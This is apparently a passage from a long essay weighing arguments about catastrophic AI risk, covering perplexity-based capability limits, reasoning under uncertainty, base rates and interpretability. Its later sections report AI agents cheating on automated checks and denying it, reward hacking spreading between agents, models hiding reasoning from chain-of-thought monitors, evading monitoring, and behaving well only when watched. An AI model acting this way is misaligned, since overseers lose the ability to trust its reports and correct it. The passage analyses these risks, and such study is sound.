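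Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it shows only that a capable machine with terrible goals is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some writers defend this modest claim and then write as though they had shown that such machines are likely. To show that, they would need evidence about how developers train AI systems and what goals result.

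### The argument without the word

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dislike the word "intelligence" as much as Kelly does. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and say that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor restate the fear of AI without the disputed word, as the fear that growing capabilities may give AI systems more power and that people may then lose control of them. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

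With specific abilities in place of "intelligence", the argument for caution looks like this:

1. There is a serious chance that developers will build systems that are better at planning, persuasion, hacking or research than the people who would have to stop them.
2. There is a serious chance that some of these systems will pursue aims that conflict with human interests, because training went wrong or because somebody told them to.
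3. If so, there is a serious chance that such a system could turn its abilities into enough power to succeed against human resistance.
4. Therefore there is a chance of grave harm, which people should guard against if it is large enough.

We can test the first premise without a theory of intelligence. A hacking test can record whether the system breaks into a protected computer. The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent can plan and finish a freelance project. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is research, whatever we call the process that produced it.

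Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in one set of experiments, the people an AI tried to persuade risked nothing or a £20 bonus they could give to charity. Many people give to charity anyway, so the experiments are weak evidence of whether an AI could talk a guard into opening a door. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, the first premise is false for persuasion, though it could still be true for hacking or research.

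Some popular arguments for danger fail if intelligence is not a single scale. One uses a diagram that places an ant, a mouse, a chimpanzee and a person along a line, with a future machine far to the right, to suggest that the machine will treat people as people treat ants. Without a single scale, we can't measure the distance from ant to person or extrapolate it to the machine. We have to extrapolate each ability separately, and some leave little room to improve on human performance. Grace points out that no machine can beat the best human players at tic-tac-toe, and that the weather is so chaotic that AI probably cannot forecast it much further ahead than people can. In chess, by contrast, machines have far surpassed the best human players.

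The argument for runaway self-improvement holds only in a weaker form. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is a scale on which to measure it. But this cycle requires only one ability, since AI systems that are good at AI research can help to build systems that are better at it.

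That loop might not improve every other ability. Kelly observes that biologists have to wait for cells to grow however clever they are, so faster AI research would not speed up their experiments as much. A loop can also be slow. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to a test of research skill. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each adds 10% more than the one before, the gain passes 150 points after ten rounds and keeps accelerating. As Grace stresses, technology already helps to improve technology, and we can only learn how quickly a particular loop runs by measuring it.

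### How much power does ability bring?

The third premise of the restated argument has the least evidence. To show how little a clever individual can do alone, Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes this to knowledge that people accumulated over many generations and to a society that lets strangers cooperate. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. We should not expect a machine somewhat better than one scientist to outdo a whole scientific community.

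This comparison works best against the idea that a lone machine would take over the world soon after passing human level. It is less reassuring about thousands of copies of a system that have read most of what people have published and can share their results instantly. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. The risk then depends on how much work these systems do together and how much of it serves aims that people did not choose.

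Grace also doubts that mental ability easily outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a modest gain for such a large difference in test scores. Money, allies, legal rights and a trustworthy reputation matter as well, and an AI system that cannot own property, vote or draw a salary starts without most of these. But a person with an IQ of 130 lives among many others who are just as clever and can check what they do, so the income comparison tells us less about a system whose work nobody can check.

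An AI system should be matched against people who can use AI tools, not unaided people. An AI artist that looks very fast beside a painter of 2015 may be hardly faster than a painter of late 2022 with an image generator. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. That is plausible for a defender who has equally good tools and time to use them. In a contest that takes seconds, the person may only slow the tool down. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is already true in chess, but they answer that few real tasks require such speed and that people can keep control of the larger system around them.

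Finally, Grace observes that much of the standard case also applies to corporations. Large companies pursue goals that differ from those of humanity, can do things that no individual can, and seek power, yet few people expect them to end civilization. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to say why. One possible reason is that a company is made of people who can refuse to cooperate, while an AI system might not need their cooperation. Whether it does in practice depends on how many jobs, passwords and bank accounts people hand over to AI systems, which researchers could measure. In 2022, Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

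### The same vagueness in a limit on AI

A missing definition is also a problem for people who want to restrain AI. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To enforce such limits, companies need a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist had already argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

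Researchers calculate perplexity by multiplying together the probabilities that a model gave to each word that actually came next, then converting the product into an average per word. If a model gave three such words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, meaning the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss from training. With natural logarithms, perplexities of 4 and 2 become about 1.39 and 0.69.

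OpenAI measures its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, this is equivalent to a fall from about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. This numerically small fall accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do. Pachocki trusts the measure on the grounds that most other AI techniques mainly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

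Perplexity can also reveal a change of pace without anyone having to define intelligence. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward successful attempts at tasks. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists, show how much that can matter:

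| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet it scores 12 points below o3. A limit based only on loss, the measure of prediction error, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

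The other drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could change their measured loss by altering the mix of training material or the format of the test. They could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying this might be "a more dangerous path". Each company also tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company may not mean the same as 0.76 at another. A shared public test would make the numbers comparable, but companies could then train their models on it.

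Even an imperfect limit could slow AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

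According to oaoage, Anthropic plans instead to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are specific abilities like those in the restated argument, and testers can measure them without agreeing on what intelligence is. They still have to choose a threshold. If a test shows that a model evades its monitor in 3 of 1,000 attempts, whether that is too many depends on what the model could do afterward.

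## What probability follows from knowing almost nothing?

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting how often civilizations survive the arrival of powerful AI, the way a tester can count how often a model evades its monitor. A tempting alternative is to infer the probability from our ignorance, reasoning that if nobody knows what will happen, any particular disaster must be unlikely. Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander argued over this idea in 2023.

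### Cowen's argument and Alexander's reply

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology beyond the short term. People at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras had little idea what was coming. The press made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means considering every specific scenario pretty unlikely. He regards extinction as a "distant possibility" like all the others, and says its being on a par with them should not impress anyone very much.

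Cowen also suspects that long arguments about AI make people too gloomy. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story that ends in "boom!" is easier to tell than one about how everything holds together. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

He has some historical support. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recall that in the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

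Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He uses that name for inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea how this will go." If astronomers spotted an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth, we would have no idea what it was going to do, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax.

Alexander then looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and considered three possibilities. One is that things very rarely kill off humanity, so only strong evidence should move us away from that low base rate, and nobody has strong evidence when things are this uncertain. Alexander answers that nobody has a base rate for alien starships or for machines smarter than people.

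Or perhaps Cowen is counting scenarios. If AI could turn out in a hundred ways and only one of them is extinction, the chance of extinction is 1%. The trouble with this method is that the estimate depends on how many scenarios someone lists. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, or buy uranium, and adding each of these reasons to the list would lower the estimated danger of the starship without changing the actual danger.

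Or perhaps Cowen gives a probability of zero to anything that nobody has proved. Alexander compares this to the reasoning of doctors who said early on that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people, then opposed quarantines as if they had evidence that it couldn't.

### Cowen's advice as a policy

These reconstructions all assume Cowen is making a forecast. A more charitable reading is that he is proposing a policy for the kind of uncertainty Knight thought nobody could measure. When people can't work out the odds in a single case, they can still follow a rule that has served them well over many cases. A shop that accepts all returns without questions may do better than one that tries to estimate each customer's honesty.

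Cowen's rule is roughly to let people develop new technology and work on the problems along the way. He supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also argues that caution would not bring "ongoing stasis", because the calm most Americans have known all their lives is ending anyway. He thinks a country that turned AI down would still face upheaval, without AI's benefits, and might have to live with a Chinese version of the technology.

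This reading answers the charge that Cowen infers safety from ignorance, but a rule's good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. The shop can survive a few dishonest customers. Suppose each major invention carried a 1% chance of destroying civilization. A civilization would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred such inventions, and if it did, it would have a perfect record despite the risk.

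The policy also relies on forecasts. Cowen rules out international cooperation, which is a judgment about present-day politics, and he allows that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. But he also expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-run prediction he says no one can make. If agnosticism applies to the benefits as well, the case for pressing ahead with AI loses much of its support.

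Cowen has since challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that others can invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that such people mostly gave him optimistic advice about the market, and that tips like buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia paid off well. This is evidence that they understood how fast AI would grow, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because no investor could profit from correctly betting on extinction.

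### Counting possibilities

Alexander's hundred scenarios apply the principle of indifference, the equal-chances rule from Knight's urn example. The probability this rule gives depends on how the possibilities are listed, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe gets 1/2. If the list is extinction, a lesser disaster, little change and great prosperity, extinction gets 1/4. If the list is extinction and ninety-nine harmless scenarios, extinction gets 1/100. A pessimist could just as well list ninety-nine ways to die and one way to survive. Arguments that count the possible goals of an AI system, and find that few of them suit people, have the same problem.

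Cowen's remark that all specific scenarios are unlikely also doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because extinction could happen in many specific ways, each of them improbable. Similarly, any exact number of raindrops you predict for a town tomorrow will probably be wrong, but rain may still be nearly certain.

Even simple cases can have more than one natural way to list the possibilities. *Failed Counterexamples To The Principle Of Indifference*, a post that defends the principle, discusses a puzzle about a bag of three balls, each black or white. There are eight possible color sequences, so the chance that all three balls are black seems to be 1/8. But there are only four possible numbers of black balls (none, one, two or three), which suggests 1/4. The right answer depends on how the bag was filled. It is 1/8 if a coin toss decided each color, and 1/4 if somebody first picked the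 number of black balls at random. So applying the principle requires some knowledge, and nobody has the equivalent knowledge about the future of AI.

Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is to answer 50%, as a person should if asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. He says anyone who gives another number is claiming to know something and should present a case. The rule would stop people from inferring a low probability from ignorance, but it has the same defect as the counting method. A University of Pittsburgh course page illustrates the defect using an object of unknown color. If "it is red", "it is black" and "it is blue" each get 1/2, they add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 1. The same happens with "AI will kill everyone", "AI will leave people alive but powerless" and "AI will make everyone free and rich."

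Wiblin reports that people put the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years at 50/50 because total nuclear war is unprecedented. He suggests asking them several questions at once. A war within the next fifty years is just as unprecedented, so by the same reasoning it should also get 50%. Both answers can be right only if there is no chance that the first such war comes in the second half of the century.

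Alexander returned to the subject in 2024 in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where he compares a fair coin, a coin biased toward an unknown side, and an unknown process whose results have been sorted into two groups and arbitrarily labeled "heads" and "tails". He says the chance of heads is 50% in every case, because 50% describes the balance between outcomes and not how much anyone knows. He is right about these examples, but the answer is 50% for the unknown process because the labels are arbitrary, so the likelier group was as likely to be called "heads" as "tails". That reasoning doesn't apply to "extinction" and "survival", because those labels weren't assigned arbitrarily.

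Alexander adds that most people who object to 50% for AI do so because they know a lot, for example that most technologies don't destroy the world. This is a good reply, but it means his rule hardly ever applies. His own estimate of the risk was 33% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, and neither number comes from the rule. He is right that "we have no idea" doesn't imply "it's unlikely", but it doesn't imply 50% or any other number either.

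### Two base rates

People do know something about the past, so a reference class might give them a better estimate than a list of possibilities. Alexander offers two classes to show how widely the resulting estimates can differ. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. A more intelligent species has also followed a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human ancestry, as when *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*. According to Alexander, the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

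A perfect record doesn't justify complete certainty. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction called the rule of succession. After s successes in n trials, it puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), as though the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure. If we count a wiped-out humanity or predecessor as a "success", the probability is 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species, so the correction hardly narrows the gap between them.

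Both classes have faults. Very few inventions could act on their own, and an invention that killed everyone would be missing from the list because nobody would be left to record it. *Homo habilis* did not design or test *Homo erectus*, and an ancestral species can disappear by gradually turning into its successor, without being killed off.

People could weight each class. Someone who puts 95% of the weight on inventions and 5% on species gets 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 93%, or about 5.6%. Most of that figure comes from the small weight on species, and no record of past events shows whether that weight should be 5% or 0.5%.

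*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, explains why extrapolating from the harm AI has caused so far, though more direct, would mislead. It would probably yield a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people worry about. Choosing among reference classes therefore requires judging which past changes resemble the one AI may bring. Fisher and Severini find that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it are divided more by such views about history and technological change than by technical facts.

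### Laplace's rule and the arrival of AGI

Laplace's rule can be used to estimate when AGI will arrive. AI researchers usually date their field to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as an attempt to build AGI, then after 70 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%.

For the next ten years, multiply the chances of failure: 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the following numerator, so the product is 71/81. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. (The San Diego scholars who think that AGI has already arrived would of course dispute the 70 failures.)

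The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried several start dates, including 1800, for the industrial revolution, and 2000, for the time when as much computing power as a human brain has became affordable. With the count brought up to 2026, they give:

| Start of the count | Years without AGI | Chance in the next year | Chance within ten years |
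|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 226 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2000 | 26 | 3.6% | 27% |

The rule also gives strange results when applied to the past. Before any attempts, it gives success a probability of 1/2, which is Alexander's answer about the bloxors. Counting one attempt per year, someone at Dartmouth who followed the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with monthly ones. After 70 years of failure, the length of an attempt hardly matters, and all these choices give 12% or 13% for the coming decade, though the optimistic starting point still pushes that figure up.

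Davidson wanted a more sensible starting point, so he looked at cases such as eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years. He used several such comparisons, though he considered them all weak, and settled on about a 1/300 chance of success in the first year of AI research. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the method still adds imaginary successes and failures to the real ones, but their proportion now reflects how hard such projects usually are.

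Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence that it is still far off. If the annual chance of success started at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. He argued that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 much below 5% must think that, even before research began, it was reasonable to expect AGI to take hundreds or thousands of years.

When each year counted as one attempt, his method gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. He also ran versions in which each 1% increase in research effort or in computing power counted as an attempt. These gave higher figures because research effort and computing power were growing fast. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

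Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI was to AGI. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the near-term probabilities, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. The evidence has changed a great deal since then, as the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index shows.

Such evidence can be combined with the 12% from Laplace's rule by expressing that probability as odds of 10 to 71. If a rise like this is four times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it isn't, the odds become 40 to 71, or about 36%. A factor of two would give 22%. People have to choose the factor based on their view of what the test measures and what is still missing, so the more evidence they use, the less their answer depends on Laplace's rule and the more it depends on the disputed theories of LeCun, Hassabis and others. Even if they knew when AGI would arrive,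 they would still have to work out what it would do.

### Can anyone justify a probability of catastrophe?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that no available method can justify a probability of extinction from AI to a skeptic. In their view, a forecaster can convince a skeptic with past cases, a theory or good judgment. For asteroids, scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to the large ones that nobody has seen. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases, and no theory covers it.

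That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

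Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) goes too far when it accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. But they argue that nobody can support any particular probability of extinction well enough to justify burdensome restrictions.

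A better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their argument undermines low numbers as much as high ones. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares two of the probabilities they distrust. They answer that people who want governments to limit freedom have to justify their estimates, but who has to justify an estimate doesn't affect how large the danger is.

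They also recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. This test is sensible, but it guards only against overestimating the risk. A government could also ask whether its policies would be adequate if the risk turned out to be 10%.

Low probabilities are also harder to hold consistently than they seem. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each is. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it did. That scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, to the average, which is ten times their stated estimate.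 The person should therefore start with a higher estimate or raise it less after such an attack.

By the same arithmetic, a high estimate may not last. Researcher Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel, observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyze. He thinks it can be reasonable to start at around 10% when a frightening possibility first comes up. Suppose further study has a 90% chance of lowering this to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The average is 10%, so the starting credence is consistent even though it will most likely fall. A worrying estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect how little anyone has been able to find out. Still, the credence stays at 10% until someone does the study.

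### Ranges instead of single numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor note that a forecaster's real belief is usually a wide range, although scoring rules require a single number. Some philosophers accept such ranges as beliefs in their own right and call them *imprecise credences*. Instead of 5%, a person might say "between 0.1% and 20%", meaning that the evidence doesn't favor any one value in that range.

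People who give a range instead of a single number can show how much they know. Two people may both say a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, although one has tossed it a thousand times and the other has never seen it. Alexander replies that listeners who care about this difference can ask. In practice they often don't, and *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* traces many misunderstandings about AI risk to different habits of speech, with some people reporting their beliefs directly and others first allowing for what nobody can foresee.

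Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can make it harder to learn from new evidence. Suppose the range is 1% to 50%, and someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Updating each end separately gives about 9% and 91%, so the range is wider even though the person has learned something. If the range covers every value between 0% and 100%, the most natural way to express total ignorance, evidence of this kind never narrows it. A person who starts with that range can't learn from experience until they rule out some values for other reasons.

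Ranges can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. One bet pays $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking at any credence above 40%. Another bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, so it is worth taking at any credence below 60%. A person whose range is 10% to 80% may refuse each bet, because each has an expected loss at some credences in that range. Together the bets earn $5 whatever happens. A defender of ranges can reply that people should judge the bets together, but that works only if the person knows both are on offer.

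In practice, a range of probabilities may not be enough to decide what to do. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, its expected value is positive whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. A range of 0.1% to 20% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the decision requires another rule, such as preparing for the worst case or using the midpoint. With a range of 2% to 20%, the safeguard is worth buying at every value, so people don't have to agree on a single number.

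## Is not understanding how an AI system works a reason to expect harm?

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree that AI companies do not fully understand what they build, and many of them consider this the best reason for caution. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Gradient descent repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and researchers then study the resulting system much as neuroscientists study a brain. He describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the company.

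Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Developers train AI systems without designing them in detail, so nobody can read a system's aims off its workings.
2. People therefore have to judge those aims by how the system has behaved so far.
3. Past behavior is a poor guide to what a system will do once it is more capable or in unfamiliar situations.
4. A very capable system with the wrong aims could do grave harm.
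5. Therefore nobody can be confident that a very capable system will be safe.

Pachocki's view is close to this conclusion. He reasons that machine intelligence comes from a different process than human intelligence, so we "cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His warning is more credible because a slowdown would cost OpenAI money, though the shared limits he favors would also hold back its rivals.

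The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, goes much further. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Ignorance alone cannot support that prediction. MIRI also makes claims about superintelligence itself, including that it would very likely pursue goals and that these would very likely be the wrong ones.

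Parents who hire a babysitter without checking references can't be sure she is honest, but they shouldn't expect her to rob them, because most people don't rob their employers. Pachocki argues that we have no such reassuring base rate for AI systems, which did not grow up as people do. But the lack of one doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect harm. For that, MIRI needs evidence about which aims training tends to produce.

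### How much can researchers read?

The first premise is about the state of *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. A model converts the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to the activity of neurons in a brain, which is similarly hard to decode.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behavior. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but they are not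 yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift away from full explanation at Google DeepMind during 2025.

Researchers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish anything in this text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down. These changes make more capable models harder to read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems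 without written reasoning.

Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence. They had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model, and many concluded that networks are hopelessly tangled. Cammarata attributes these neurons to ordinary design flaws in the early models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one old image model made sense, but at least 99% did after improvements that changed neither the model's size nor its training data. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights.

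testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies that outsiders don't know whether such methods work on the private designs of the leading companies, though some of the work probably carries over. And understanding neurons is only part of understanding aims. A tenant may know every word in a lease and still be unable to tell who has to pay when a tree falls on the garage. The first premise therefore holds for now, but it describes a gap in present knowledge that research may close.

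### Anesthetics and the value of a record

Doctors have long used drugs they could not explain. William Morton used ether to put a patient to sleep in Boston in 1846, when nobody knew how ether worked, and scientists still debate exactly how general anesthetics cause unconsciousness. Patients accept these drugs because so many earlier patients have taken them and woken up.

Statisticians can use such a record to estimate an upper limit on the risk. Suppose surgeons have used a drug in 3,000 operations and it has killed nobody. If it killed 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher death rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit. The 95% describes how surprising the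 record would be if the drug were more dangerous, which is not quite the same as a 95% probability that it is safer.

This calculation does not depend on how the drug works. Not understanding how something works is not, by itself, a reason to expect harm from it. Surgeons did not understand how ether worked, but after thousands of safe operations they would have been wrong to expect it to cause harm.

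But 3,000 trials can easily miss a rare danger. Halothane, an anesthetic that became popular in the late 1950s, occasionally causes severe liver damage. If it does so in 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that no case will occur in 3,000 operations. Rare failures matter even more for a system that people use constantly. An AI agent that fails slightly less than once in 1,000 tasks could fail almost 10,000 times a day if it did 10 million tasks a day. To be confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

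The calculation also assumes that somebody notices each failure. Surgeons notice when a patient dies, but an agent that cheats may leave work that looks finished. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and proposes planting loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The US standards agency NIST likewise says its counts of cheating may omit cases that its current tool missed. Asking the model may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked. If testers catch only half of all failures, 3,000 trials without a detected failure put the true rate below about 1 in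 500, twice the earlier limit.

### Is a more capable system still the same thing?

A record applies only to conditions like those in which it was collected. A drug that was safe for 3,000 healthy adults may not be safe for newborns, so doctors run new trials before giving it to them.

A small change in conditions can greatly change how the same AI model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see one another's work, and some cheated to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the check had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

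A tester who had measured only the 2% would have been badly wrong about agents with a cheating neighbor. The 3,000-trial calculation assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. That is true of ether, since one patient's bad reaction doesn't spread to another, but Vaid's results also undermine this assumption for AI agents.

Greater capability also changes the conditions, because it gives a system new options. A program that cannot break into a bank will never have robbed one, but that record is not evidence of how it will behave once it can. A capable system may also recognize when people are testing it. Ether works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but an AI system might not. Pachocki stresses that future AI systems must keep human values even when they believe nobody is supervising them. If a system behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching, more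 supervised trials will not reveal the problem.

A theory sometimes lets engineers predict how something will behave in conditions they have no experience with. For example, they can test a small model of a bridge in a wind tunnel and use physics to scale up the result. The equivalent for AI would be a theory of *generalization*, meaning how a system extends what it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this kind and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. Not understanding a system matters most when it is used in conditions where it hasn't been tried. A hospital can do without a theory of ether as long as it keeps giving ether to similar patients, but an AI company keeps changing both the system and what people use it for.

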